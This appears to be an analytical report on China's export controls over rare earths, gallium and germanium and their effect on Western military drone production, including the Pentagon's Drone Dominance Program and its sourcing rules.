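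SMM reports that Chinese companies are also making more magnets with little or no heavy rare earth. If drone magnets contained 1% dysprosium, 7 million drones would need only 1.4 to 4.2 tonnes of it. China's April 2025 controls covered heavy rare earths and the magnets that contain them, so they would not apply to drone magnets made without heavy rare earths.

Bigger motors have less room for compromise on magnets. The MAD 3515 IPE drone motor, which can lift 3.6 kilograms, has magnets rated for 150°C, according to RCDrone. NdFeB magnets usually need dysprosium or terbium at such temperatures. UST Media, a trade publisher on uncrewed systems, writes that many motor makers choose samarium-cobalt magnets instead, partly because they corrode less. Samarium, like dysprosium and terbium, is a Chinese-controlled rare earth.

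#### Civilian buyers

Carmakers use far more magnets than drone makers. Each electric car's drive motor contains 2 to 4 kilograms of magnets, according to the IEA. SMM's *NdFeB Production May Increase Slightly in 2025* gives 57,000 tonnes for China's electric vehicles in 2024 and forecasts 75,000 for 2025, while wind turbines there used another 9,735 tonnes in 2024. Argus Media forecast a little over 60,000 tonnes for electric vehicles worldwide in 2025, which is less than SMM's forecast for China alone, so at least one of the two is wrong. By either figure, electric vehicles need well over a hundred times as much magnet material as 7 million attack drones.

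In peacetime, drone makers are at a disadvantage in buying magnets because carmakers can promise a magnet factory steady orders for years. General Motors, for instance, was the first named customer for the Fort Worth magnet plant. If China stopped all magnet exports, buyers elsewhere would lose 57,000 tonnes a year, almost three-quarters of their supply, and have to share the remaining 21,000. A small drone company bidding on its own might get nothing.

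If a government put military orders first, carmakers would lose little of their magnet supply. Seven million quadcopters need as much magnet material as 35,000 to 210,000 electric cars, and more than 17 million electric cars were sold worldwide in 2024. Manufacturers would still have to make drone magnets from that material, either by cutting small curved pieces from blocks made for cars, which wastes a good deal of it, or by pressing new magnets from the same alloy.

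## Can China withhold the materials, and what has happened when it tried?

China's Ministry of Commerce requires a licence for each sale of gallium or rare earths abroad, which officials can grant, delay or refuse. Because China licenses individual sales instead of banning exports worldwide, it can in principle supply a foreign carmaker while refusing a missile maker that wants the same metal.

### How the controls work

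The licences apply to dual-use items, which have both civil and military uses. A Chinese exporter has to declare who will end up using the goods and for what purpose. Officials can ask for evidence about the foreign buyer before they decide, and customs officers check the shipments. The USCC calls the system deliberately opaque. Officials can hold up a sale without announcing it, and they learn from the paperwork which foreign factories depend on which Chinese materials.

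Two stricter rules apply to the United States, both from a notice that the ministry issued on 3 December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its controls on advanced chips. According to *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the notice prohibits exports of dual-use items to US military users or for military uses. It also bars, in principle, exports of gallium, germanium, antimony or superhard materials to any buyer in the United States. Anyone in any country who breaks these rules by passing Chinese goods to an American buyer is legally responsible. The USCC reports that the ministry warned South Korean makers of transformers, batteries and electric cars that violations could bring major sanctions.

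The military end-use ban covers only dual-use items, which leaves a gap for small drones because ordinary neodymium magnets are not on China's control list. A Chinese company could therefore probably sell these magnets to a maker of attack drones without a licence, though it might prefer not to take the risk.

In October 2025 the ministry went much further and claimed authority over goods made in other countries. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) lists three cases in which a company outside China would need a Chinese licence to export a listed item:

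- The item contains certain Chinese rare earths that make up at least 0.1% of its value.
- A foreign factory made it with Chinese technology for separating rare earths, making magnets or similar steps.
- The item came from China in the first place.

At the 0.1% threshold, a listed component worth $200 would need a licence if it contained 20 cents' worth of the Chinese rare earths in question. Under the notice, the ministry would in principle refuse sales to any foreign military user, whereas the 2024 ban applies only to American military use. The ministry would also refuse sales to companies on its control lists and to any subsidiary in which such a company holds 50% or more.

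The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) compares these rules to the American ones that restrict foreign-made goods containing American technology. China was due to start applying its rules to foreign-made goods on 1 December 2025 but suspended that part in November, so nobody knows whether a magnet maker in Japan or Germany would obey. The USCC expects foreign companies to resist if they have to choose between Chinese and American export rules.

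### From the 2010 embargo to the 2027 deadlines

China first withheld rare earths in 2010, after a Japanese coast guard ship and a Chinese fishing boat collided near the disputed Senkaku Islands. Exports to Japan stopped, although China never officially called it a ban. Japan bought more than 90% of its rare earths from China at the time, and it soon released the boat's captain. It then spent 100 billion yen, about $1.2 billion, on foreign mines, stockpiles, recycling and substitutes. By 2025 its dependence on China had fallen to about 60%.

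The Chinese government also changed its approach after the dispute. According to the USCC, officials realised that smugglers were taking rare earths out of the country and that Beijing did not fully control the industry. They cut the number of producers from over 100 to six by 2016. In 2020, an Export Control Law brought the licence rules into one system. China's controls since then are therefore better organised than the 2010 embargo.

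| Date | What China did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Informally halted rare earth exports to Japan | The collision near the Senkaku Islands |
| August 2023 | Required licences for gallium and germanium | US chip controls of October 2022 |
| October 2024 | Sanctioned the American drone maker Skydio | A dispute over Taiwan |
| December 2024 | Banned dual-use exports for US military use, and sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | New US chip controls |
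| April 2025 | Required licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them | US tariffs |
| October 2025 | Added five rare earths and claimed authority over foreign-made goods | A US rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies |
| November 2025 | Suspended the October rules and the ban on selling the three metals to the United States | A deal between Presidents Trump and Xi |
| January–February 2026 | Restricted exports to Japan and listed Japanese companies | What the ministry calls Japan's "remilitarization" |
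| June 2026 | Barred ten US companies from receiving dual-use items | The Pentagon's longer list of "Chinese military companies" |
| November 2026 | Extended both suspensions by two months | Continuing trade talks |

Chinese manufacturers also limited sales of drone components to the United States and Europe in December 2024, according to the USCC. Unlike the mineral controls, these limits applied to parts that a drone maker can install directly.

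The measures against Japan target specific companies. In February 2026 the ministry placed 20 Japanese entities, including Subaru and Mitsubishi Materials, on a watch list because it could not verify who used their imports and for what. It added others to its export control list. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times links to its reports on both decisions in *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

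In June 2026, China barred ten American companies, including the drone makers Red Cat and Teal Drones, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026). The law firm notes that China chose industries in which it already traded little with the United States. Adamas Intelligence's *China blacklists MP Materials and USA Rare Earth* likewise calls the listing of the two rare earth companies largely symbolic, because MP Materials had already decided not to buy critical equipment and materials from China.

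The suspensions have left a mixture of active and paused controls:

| Control | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium (2023) | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users or for military uses (2024) | In force |
| Ban on sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States (2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them (April 2025) | In force |
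| Licences for five more rare earths, and authority over foreign-made goods (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to ten US companies (June 2026) | In force |

An American chipmaker can therefore apply to buy Chinese gallium today, but a company that wants it for a military radar cannot legally get it. China announced the two suspensions separately, so they have different end dates. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports the suspension of the October rules, and Global Times reports the one for the three metals. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) confirms that exporters still need case-by-case licences for the seven rare earths that China put under control in April 2025, which include dysprosium and terbium.

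Global Trade Alert's *China* reports that the claim over foreign-made goods would take effect on 11 January 2027 without another extension. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports no new agreement on rare earths.

### What happened to exports

China has restricted some countries and materials far more than others. *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that total magnet exports reached a record in the first half of 2026, even though China held back shipments to the United States and, from January, to Japan.

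The restricted countries still receive many magnets. China sent the United States 512 tonnes in August 2026, 13% less than a year earlier, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). At 20 to 60 grams per drone, that would be enough for 9 to 26 million small quadcopters. China Economic Review's *Japan's rare earth imports see continued decline as China's trade limits continue* (2026) puts August shipments to Japan at 212 tonnes, down 17%. The decline in July was 52%, so one month's figure is weak evidence of the trend.

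Exports of scarcer materials fell much further. China sent the United States 17 tonnes of yttrium products in the eight months after the April 2025 controls, down 95% from 333 tonnes in the eight months before, according to Reuters' *Rare earth shortages worsen in US aerospace, chips despite trade truce* (2026). Yttrium is one of the seven rare earths on the April list, and engine makers need it for coatings that stop hot parts from melting.

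Reuters' *China rare earth firms halt some US shipments over geopolitical worries* (2026) reported a partial recovery by September 2026. After two months without yttrium exports to the United States, China shipped 27 tonnes in July, more than it had sent in those first eight months. Exports for the year were still about half their 2024 level. Japan fared worse, having received no terbium from China in 2026 by early September, compared with 20 tonnes over the same months of 2025. Its gallium supply from China was down 65%.

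China has also restricted the inputs other countries need to make their own magnets. Bloomberg's *US Rare Earth Firms Still See China Curbs Despite Trump Deal* (December 2025) reports that China was sending more finished magnets to the United States, but that American companies still could not get the inputs to make them, according to more than a dozen people in the industry and government. Such a policy keeps American motor factories running but slows the growth of competitors to China's magnet makers.

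### What happened to prices

Prices outside China rose slowly at first. In early July 2023, within days of China announcing the gallium licences, the price in Rotterdam rose by about a tenth, according to Fastmarkets' *Are China's export curbs on gallium and germanium a political symbol*. China's December 2024 ban on exports to the United States had even less immediate effect on European prices. In *China's tighter gallium, germanium export controls*, one European trader told Fastmarkets that China had only made official what it was already doing.

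The larger increase came in mid-2025, when licences became harder to get. Argus' *European Ga, Ge prices surge on supply squeeze* (2025) reports that exporters were waiting more than three months for approval and that China exported no gallium at all in May. These are the European prices per kilogram from the same reports:

| Date | Gallium | Germanium |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2023, just before China announced licences | $250–265 | – |
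| 6 December 2024, three days after the ban on sales to the United States | $470–550 | $2,900–3,000 |
| 24 July 2025, after months of stricter licensing | $850–900 | $4,100–4,400 |

China exported 5,058 kilograms of germanium in the first half of 2025, 59% less than a year earlier. Its gallium exports fell by only 9% in the same period, yet the price of gallium rose by about half. Buyers were probably reacting to the risk of future shortages as well as to the drop in supply.

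Germanium became cheaper inside China, as gallium had. Project Blue's *US and EU germanium prices surge as material remains scarce* puts the Chinese price at $2,041 a kilogram in August 2025, 23% below its October 2024 peak and about half the American price. The gap later widened. In spring 2026 the IEA found that germanium cost almost three times as much in Europe as in China, and that gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost around five times as much. China had suspended its ban on sales to the United States several months earlier, so the licences alone were enough to maintain the price gap.

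In February 2026 Reuters reported that yttrium cost about 69 times as much as a year before. CRU's *Rare earths prices reach an inflection point as the market heats up* forecasts that the 2026 price in Rotterdam will be 78 times the price in China.

### Stopped factories and late weapons

The best-documented stoppages hit civilian companies. In April and May 2025 the magnet controls disrupted supplies to carmakers around the world, as Reuters' *Fall in China's exports of rare earth magnets stokes supply chain fears* (2025) recounts. Some had to cut or temporarily suspend production, according to IEA findings that the energy trade publisher Enlit reported. Carmakers keep small stocks, so they ran short quickly. A licence system can therefore halt factories within weeks, even when the ministry intends to approve most civilian sales.

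The yttrium shortage came closer to affecting the arms industry. Two North American companies that make engine coatings told Reuters they had paused production for lack of material. One of them was turning away smaller and foreign customers to supply larger ones, including engine makers. As of February 2026, the shortage had not reduced jet engine output, because suppliers rationed the remaining yttrium in favour of the large manufacturers, much as a government would in a war.

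The US-China Business Council surveyed American companies in February and March 2026, according to a summary by Adamas Intelligence. Of the 38 companies directly affected by the mineral controls, 29% had switched to suppliers outside China and 47% were still looking for one. The council described yttrium and samarium-cobalt magnets as "nearly unobtainable". The samarium shortage matters because the Geological Survey's estimates rank samarium first among Chinese materials whose loss would harm missile makers. The survey of companies does not report whether any missile maker ran out.

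Defence companies have particular trouble buying gallium and germanium. Argus found in July 2025 that some sellers hesitated to supply defence companies at all, because they feared losing their own Chinese supply. Lockheed Martin and Raytheon were under a complete Chinese ban on dual-use items. Even so, Lockheed's sales of missiles and fire control systems rose by almost 12% in the first half of 2025, and in May Raytheon delivered its first THAAD radar with an antenna built entirely on gallium nitride. The companies could have bought the metal for these products long before the ban, so the sales and the delivery do not prove that they had secured a new supply.

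None of these reports names a finished weapon that a company delivered late because of a Chinese export control. Companies and armed forces have good reason to keep such delays secret, so the silence is weak evidence that none occurred. The clearest public cases of disruption involve drone suppliers:

- After China sanctioned Skydio in October 2024, the company lost its battery supplier. It rationed customers to one battery per drone and expected no replacement supplier until spring 2025.
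- In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that a maker of drone parts for the US military had delayed orders by up to two months while it looked for magnets from outside China.

Skydio's problem was with a finished part and involved no mineral licence. The magnet case is direct evidence that a material control delayed military production, but the delay was two months at one supplier, far short of a halt. Both companies also bought in small quantities, and the yttrium shortage suggests that small buyers suffer first.

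### How the metals leak

Chinese metal has reached American buyers despite the bans. According to Hart and Funaiole, a US company reported in July 2025 that Chinese suppliers were successfully shipping gallium by labelling it as other materials and sending it through third countries. Project Blue links China's crackdown on germanium exports to a belief that Chinese germanium had entered the United States despite the ban.

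Gallium consumption is another sign that banned material still reached American buyers or that they found ways around the ban. Schnebele estimates that American companies used 19,000 kilograms in 2025, even though the ban was in force for ten months of that year. Some of the gallium came from stocks or recycling, and some may have come through refiners in Japan or Germany.

Nobody can say how much gallium arrived illegally. Hart and Funaiole explain that customs agencies record it in different ways, and that companies move it back and forth between their own plants. One of the main suppliers to North America has sites in both Canada and the United States, so the same kilogram can cross a border more than once and be counted each time.

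These metals are easy to smuggle because they are used in small quantities, which is also why withholding them looks like such a powerful weapon. One hundred kilograms of germanium takes up about 19 litres, less than a suitcase holds. At August 2025 prices, someone who bought that much in China and sold it in the United States would have made nearly $200,000 before costs. Hundreds of tonnes of magnets would be harder to hide.

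Controlled materials also seem to have reached foreign armies. Squire Patton Boggs' *China expands export control* reports that when China's ministry announced the October 2025 rules, it said foreign organisations had been passing on Chinese rare earths, directly or after processing, and that some had ended up in military use. The ministry had an interest in saying this because it was justifying wider controls, but it was also admitting that end-user declarations had failed to keep the material from armies.

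China has since made smuggling riskier. Since 1 July 2026, it has offered rewards for reporting evasion of its mineral controls and required freight companies and banks to report suspicious shipments. As the scheme began, Adamas Intelligence predicted that it would all but end rerouting through third countries. That will be hard to check because nobody has been able to measure the smuggling.

### Does withholding work?

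Analysts who stress China's power to deny materials point to the shortages that persisted through the truce. When China announced the October 2025 rules, Gracelin Baskaran of CSIS warned that they raised the risks for American defence supply (*China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*, 2025). The trade figures support part of this view, since they show that China can restrict exports of one material, such as yttrium, or to one country, such as Japan, while its total magnet exports reach a record.

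Cutting off only a country's military is harder than cutting off the whole country. The ministry relies on declarations that foreign companies can falsify, and Chinese suppliers respond to the uncertainty by refusing lawful customers. Reuters' sources described four cases in which Chinese firms refused to ship material to the United States in case someone resold it to a banned user. Others stopped shipping after China sanctioned an American supply-chain auditor in August 2026, because they feared punishment for answering the auditor's questions. This caution makes the controls stricter in practice than the law requires, but it affects civilian companies as well as military ones.

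Sceptics expect high prices to defeat the controls. *Sand Slipping Through Fingers*, a study of the gallium and germanium controls by India's Takshashila Institution, proposes a test. China has succeeded if American consumption falls sharply and attempts at substitution fail, but not if high prices bring new producers into the market. The result is still open. Companies have announced gallium projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea, but announcements alone do not add to supply. The Japanese case suggests that China does lose customers, but slowly, since Japan took about 15 years to cut its dependence by a third.

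The cost to China's own exporters is a weaker objection. Producers without export licences have to sell at low domestic prices, but those with licences can charge much more. Rare earth exports fell 8.7% by weight in the first ten months of 2026, according to ПРАЙМ's *Китай сократил экспорт редкоземельных металлов на 8,7%* (2026), a Russian news report. But their value in October was $82 million, 45% higher than a year earlier, according to Global Times' *China's foreign trade rises 20% in first 10 months of 2026* (2026). China's total exports that month were worth about $390 billion. Even if the $82 million leaves out finished magnets, as it probably does, the government could give up the whole trade with little effect on the economy, though the damage to China's reputation as a supplier would be greater.

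Enforcement also depends on who makes the product. The USCC argues that Beijing has much better control over industries with a few state-owned producers, such as rare earths, than over those with many private ones. By that reasoning, dysprosium should be easier to withhold than drone motors and propellers, which many small Chinese firms make. Beijing can still easily cut off a named buyer such as Skydio, because every supplier knows which company to avoid.

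So far the controls have done more to win concessions than to disarm anyone. Reva Goujon, a strategist at the research firm Rhodium Group, told Reuters that China had used them very effectively to restrain the American agency that runs export controls. China has sought similar trades with Europe. In October 2026 it said it was ready to keep approving rare earth licences for European buyers and hoped Europe would help settle licence cases involving Chinese companies, according to Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026). Bargaining this way gives China a reason to keep supplies flowing, because after a total cut-off it would have nothing more to threaten.

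In a war with the United States, China would have much less reason for restraint. The USCC considers a case in which China stops mineral exports as soon as fighting begins. Chinese officials would no longer need to distinguish carmakers from missile makers, because neither would receive anything. American buyers would depend on third countries willing to sell to them, and China could threaten to cut off those countries too. The existing controls have caused serious shortages or price rises for yttrium, samarium-cobalt magnets and gallium, which matter mostly for jet engines, missiles and radars. Small attack drones need little or none of these materials, so a cut-off would affect them mainly by reducing the supply of ordinary magnets, batteries and finished parts.

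## What happened when the United States tried to build drones without Chinese parts?

Since December 2025 the Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program has been buying small attack drones under rules that exclude more Chinese parts with each round of orders. The program is the closest thing to a test of how American drone makers would cope if China stopped supplying them with parts, although here the restriction comes from the buyer rather than from a Chinese embargo.

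### How the programme works

The Pentagon plans to spend $1.1 billion on drones over four rounds. According to its call for second-round bids, S2MARTS's *Drone Dominance Program* (2026), the Pentagon announces quantities and prices in advance, then buys from the companies that do best in a flying contest called a Gauntlet. To enter the second contest, a company had to pass a qualifying event at its own expense and then deliver 120 drones on time. A company that delivered late lost its place and its payment. Soldiers flew the drones in the contest, and each winner was to receive an order for at least 4,000.

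The orders are also meant to create a market for American parts. Travis Metz runs the programme at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. Zoldi reports in *Fly, Rinse, Repeat* that Metz wants to end up with three or four large producers of simple attack drones and a broad group of parts suppliers that can expand in a war.

The Pentagon has already scaled back its drone plans. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* describes a plan for about 340,000 drones over two years, with the price of each falling from $5,000 to $2,300. By June 2026, the Pentagon was aiming for more than 200,000 drones and a final price of about $3,000. Stricter sourcing may be one reason for the change, but the Pentagon's requests for longer range and better resistance to jamming may be another.

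The sourcing rules take effect in steps and exclude parts from "covered countries", mainly China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The table is based on the April 2026 schedule, as Inside Unmanned Systems' *Inside the Drone Dominance Supply Chain* describes it.

| Minimum from | Motors and magnets | Batteries | Electronics |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 (second round) | Motors assembled outside covered countries | Packs assembled outside covered countries; nothing from CATL, the Chinese battery maker, or other blacklisted companies | Flight controllers assembled outside covered countries |
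| February 2027 (third round) | Magnets made and motors wound outside covered countries; origin of the rare earths disclosed | Cells from outside covered countries | Satellite navigation receivers from outside covered countries |
| August 2027 (fourth round) | At least the February rules | At least the February rules | Flight controller software stored and controlled by a US entity, open to government audit |

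A motor assembled in Taiwan with Chinese magnets could therefore pass in August 2026 but not in February 2027. Oleksandr Kopyl, a Ukrainian investor, reads the schedule more strictly. He writes in LB.ua's *Tougher than the NDAA* that the magnets must come from outside the covered countries, and that only their raw material may be Chinese until 2027. He seems to apply this rule from August 2026.

On 23 July 2026 the Pentagon revised the schedule and added that its ultimate goal was "a wholly domestic" supply chain. The April rules allowed American drone makers to use Japanese or Taiwanese parts, but the new goal would exclude many of the suppliers best placed to replace Chinese ones.

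### The first round

In February 2026, 25 companies flew about 800 sorties at Fort Benning in Georgia, and the Pentagon ordered drones from 11 of the companies. It wanted half of each order delivered within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. The programme's public tracker is the basis for two trade reports on the companies' progress, Breaking Defense's *Under ‘Drone Dominance’ push, Pentagon begins receiving small drones* (2026) and Roblin's *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026).

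| | Drones ordered | Drones shipped or delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan for July 2026 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Tracker, early June 2026 | 20,000 | 2,960, of which the Pentagon had accepted 1,040 |
| Tracker, 25 August 2026 | 22,320 | 13,440 |

More than five months after the contest, the companies had delivered 60% of the drones ordered. Officials said 30,000 drones had been ordered, but the tracker showed fewer on both dates. Deliveries sped up over the summer, to more than 10,000 drones in under three months, which suggests a slow start more than a fixed limit on output.

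Only three companies had delivered their full orders. Neros, a Californian start-up, delivered 2,400 drones, Ukrainian Defense Drones 2,000 and Griffon Aerospace 1,920. The other eight had delivered about 7,100 between them, roughly half of what they owed. Neros had specialised in mass production early and had also been the first to complete an earlier Army order. In August the Pentagon rewarded it with an order for 2,000 more.

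Roblin's "likely culprit" for the delays is a shortage of parts that meet American law, particularly sensors, motors, batteries, computer chips, speed controllers and navigation systems. This is an inference from the tracker and from conditions in the industry, because the tracker gives no reasons. Other causes probably contributed:

- **A replaced supplier.** Napatree came third in the contest, but Perennial Autonomy later took its place on the tracker and had delivered nothing. First-round orders ranged from 1,500 to 3,000 drones, so this one change could account for between a sixth and a third of the 8,880 missing drones.
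- **Inspections.** The Pentagon had not yet accepted any of the drones delivered by Ukrainian Defense Drones, Skycutter or ModalAI. Inspectors may have found forbidden parts, or the paperwork may have been slow. Either way, these drones already count as delivered, so inspections do not explain the missing ones.
- **Money.** The Pentagon pays on delivery, so a small company has to finance thousands of motors and batteries before it earns anything.

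### Most of the first drones probably had Chinese motors

Metz said in spring 2026 that the first round allowed Chinese components in certain categories. That round therefore did not test whether the United States could build drones without Chinese parts. In July, he told Stone, a Reuters reporter, that "the vast majority" of drones bought in an earlier phase likely contained Chinese motors.

Skycutter, a British company and one of the winners, gave a different account. It entered a drone developed with the Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall. In Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026), its representative said the two firms had redesigned the drone to exclude all Chinese parts, and that the programme required this. Metz is the better authority on his own rules, so Skycutter may have gone further than it had to, perhaps to prepare for later rounds.

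DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s growing list of ‘made in America’ drones has a loophole* (2025) explains that Congress, worried about spying, used the defence act for fiscal year 2020 to ban Chinese drone parts that store or transmit data, such as cameras and radios. The ban did not cover motors, which cannot send data. By November 2025, most of the drones on the Pentagon's approved list, known as the Blue List, had Chinese motors.

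A lack of non-Chinese motors therefore cannot explain most of the first-round delay, unless many companies were already switching to them to meet the August rules. The other shortages Roblin described are a better explanation, since the law did restrict chips, sensors and navigation systems.

### The second round

Nineteen companies entered the second contest, at Fort Carson in Colorado in August 2026. Metz said that none of their drones could contain banned parts such as Chinese brushless motors or battery packs. The ban on Chinese motors evidently did not stop companies from designing good drones, which flew much better than those in the first contest. According to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, all 11 models in the long-distance test reached 15 kilometres. In the first contest, only 24% of drones had flown 10 kilometres.

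If the Pentagon enforced its entry rule for the contest, the 19 companies delivered at least 2,280 drones on time without Chinese motors or battery packs. That output is far below what a war would require, but it is more than a set of hand-built prototypes.

In September the Pentagon said it would buy about 60,000 drones from the winners. Terrill (2026), in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*, reports orders of 14,000 from Neros and 8,000 from Perennial. Perennial received one of the largest orders of the second round, although by late August it had delivered none of its first-round drones. It had, however, supplied many other drones directly to American units.

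These 60,000 drones will be a far better test of the August rules than the contest was. Another contest, for drones that drop bombs, was due to begin in October. The third round is due in spring 2027, and the programme should end that autumn. Metz expected to have ordered just under 200,000 drones in total by February 2027.

### Ukraine builds the same kind of drone with Chinese parts

Metz expects Ukraine to make six to seven million small attack drones in 2026, or roughly 500,000 a month. At that rate, Ukrainian factories would take less than a day to build as many drones as the 11 American suppliers had delivered by late August, and about 12 days to build as many as the entire American programme. SkyFall alone makes 123,000 drones a month, according to its partner Skycutter.

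OSW (2025), a research institute in Warsaw, estimated that Ukraine made about 2.2 million drones of all types in 2024. It expected more than 4.5 million in 2025, including over two million FPV drones. RANE's *Ukraine EU drone deal will expand production and scale combat tested technology* (2026) cites President Zelensky's figure of about 10 million a year in July 2026 and his aim of doubling it.

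Ukraine has not had to give up Chinese parts to do this. The same RANE report describes a €6 billion loan from the European Union, Ukraine's main lender, for buying drones. In the same month that the Pentagon tightened its rules, the EU relaxed its own to let Kyiv spend part of the loan on Chinese components, because European suppliers could not provide enough of them.

Ukrainian firms have moved some production home, mostly easier work such as making frames and assembling battery packs. Motor production has moved more slowly. Some firms wind their own motors, but in November 2025 RUSI still listed motors, flight controllers and sensors among the Chinese parts found everywhere in such drones. It described production outside China as slowly emerging.

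Kopyl's May 2026 article suggests that this had not changed much. He puts motors first among the parts Ukraine should learn to make, ahead of circuit boards, antennas, optics and batteries. He writes that Ukrainian manufacturers still buy Chinese components through intermediaries, and warns that new Chinese restrictions on motors, flight controllers, video transmitters or thermal cameras would be very hard to overcome quickly.

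The comparison with Ukraine doesn't isolate the effect of Chinese parts. Ukraine has been at war since 2022 and has hundreds of experienced drone makers, and its army uses up whatever they build. OSW reports that Ukraine set aside about $18.5 billion for Ukrainian-made drones in 2025. That is 17 times the budget of the American programme. With that much money and a free choice of suppliers, the United States would build far more drones than it does now.

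American officials are trying to draw on Ukrainian companies' experience in building drones without importing Chinese parts. All six Ukrainian companies that the Pentagon invited to the second contest had formed joint ventures with American manufacturers or were negotiating them, because they must produce in the United States to win future orders. General Cherry, for instance, agreed to work with Wilcox Industries in New Hampshire.

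### How many American suppliers are there?

In May 2026 the Wall Street Journal published a visual analysis of the parts in military quadcopters and China's lead in manufacturing and cost. Owen West, the director of the Defense Innovation Unit, objected on X that the article left out "the dozens of U.S. companies" now making drone components.

War on the Rocks' *At a Glance* (2026) counted companies based in the United States that claim to meet the legal sourcing rules or have a recognised certificate, and grouped them under eight types of component. It found about 36 companies in 3D printing for drones and 17 that make flight controllers and their software. The Pentagon's catalogue of approved parts lists 135 companies, some of them foreign.

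West is therefore right that dozens of suppliers exist, but their number is a poor measure of capacity, since a workshop that winds 50 motors a day counts as much as a factory that winds 50,000. War on the Rocks also counted companies once for each type of part they make. Most companies certify themselves, and their claims are not always reliable. When assessors for the Blue List take drones apart, they find counterfeit parts, chips of unknown origin with their markings removed, and control equipment from China. In July 2026 the FCC (2026), which approves radio equipment for sale, moved to withdraw approvals from a company it accused of falsely claiming to build its drone in the United States.

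The count is more useful for comparing types of part. War on the Rocks credits the 2020 ban on Chinese flight controllers with producing a strong group of American suppliers. Motors were exempt, and Michael Robbins, who heads the American drone industry association, says this left the motor market outside China very immature. So a ban combined with military orders can create an industry, but American suppliers of flight controllers had about six years to develop. The programme's first rule on motors took effect four months after the Pentagon published the detailed schedule.

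### The 2027 limits on magnets, gallium and germanium

The law is also moving from finished parts towards raw materials. An existing statute restricts the Pentagon's purchases of neodymium-iron-boron and samarium-cobalt magnets, tungsten, tantalum and molybdenum from the four covered countries. Sopcisak, Leibham and colleagues (2026), in *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Defense Supply Chains, Critical Materials*, describe two changes that Congress has already passed:

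- From 1 January 2027, the ban extends to material that a covered country mined, refined or separated. A magnet made in Japan from rare earths refined in China would then fall under it.
- On 18 December 2027, gallium and germanium join the list of restricted materials, which could affect radar chips and the lenses of thermal cameras.

Under the January change, the Pentagon will be allowed to buy only part of the output of many magnet factories outside China, because those factories use Chinese rare earths.

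Exceptions remain for some electronic devices, some recycled material and ordinary commercial products. From January, the commercial exception will not cover products that are at least half restricted material by weight. Magnets make up far less than half the weight of a complete drone, so a commercial model could still qualify, but a drone designed to carry a warhead may not count as a commercial product.

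Executive Order 14415, which President Trump signed on 20 July 2026, makes waivers of the ban harder to get. Until now, officials could grant one if no lawful material was available. From 1 January 2027, a company will normally have to name the source of the forbidden material, prove that it searched exhaustively for an alternative, and commit to a timetable for removing the material. A company that cites the lack of an approved American source must also show that it is spending money to qualify one. Officials can still grant waivers for national security reasons.

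The order also tells the Pentagon to trace its critical supply chains back to the raw materials. The Pentagon has until 16 January 2027 to write the guidance, and binding regulations are to follow within 90 days. If companies comply, the Pentagon will learn which weapons depend on which Chinese materials. CSIS says it often does not know this now. The order can forbid contractors to use Chinese magnets, but Sopcisak and colleagues point out that it provides no funding and places no purchase orders, so it does not pay anyone to make replacements.

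Washington has also restricted civilian drones. Since December 2025 the FCC has refused to approve new foreign models and critical parts, with exceptions until 1 January 2028 for Blue List products and for drones with at least 65% American content. Trump imposed tariffs on imported drones and components on 13 August 2026, according to DLA Piper (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Bolsters National Security and Strengthens U.S. Supply Chains* (2026) gives the rate as 100% for certain critical components, drones above 25 kilograms and drones with thermal cameras. These measures could give American parts makers civilian customers, whose orders would continue after the military programme ends.

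### Ore, magnets, motors or orders?

A shortage of ore did not delay these deliveries, because the magnets for the whole first-round order would weigh a few tonnes at most. A shortage of finished magnets is unlikely to have delayed them either, because most of the motors were probably Chinese and came with magnets inside.

For the second round, motor manufacturing is a more likely limit. In late 2025 a former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that his or her guess was that the United States could make perhaps 100,000 small brushless motors a year, compared with 100 million in China. That would be enough for 25,000 quadcopters, but the second-round orders need about 240,000 motors. If the guess was roughly right, drone makers must either have found motors in allied countries, which the August rules permit, or be relying on US motor production to grow very rapidly.

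Price matters less to the Pentagon than to Ukraine because the Pentagon is buying relatively few, expensive drones. The same official put Chinese motors at $12 to $25 each and American ones at $100 to $225. A set of four American motors would cost $400 to $900, which the Pentagon can afford in a $5,000 drone. The same set would raise the cost of a $500 Ukrainian drone to between about $800 and $1,350.

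Several people in the industry think the shortage came from a lack of orders. Robbins said that nobody had asked for motors from outside China until recently, so nobody had built the factories. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute said that small motors earn too little profit to attract American manufacturers. The official thought that motors could be made without advanced factories. If they are right, steady orders should end the shortage within a few years. But even 200,000 drones need only 800,000 motors, less than 1% of the official's estimate of yearly Chinese output, so the programme may be too small to support large factories. In November 2026 the Pentagon was reportedly in early talks with General Motors, Ford and the parts maker Magna about supplying drone components, but profit margins were an obstacle there too (Betz, 2026, *Pentagon reportedly in talks with GM, Ford to scale US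 military drone*).

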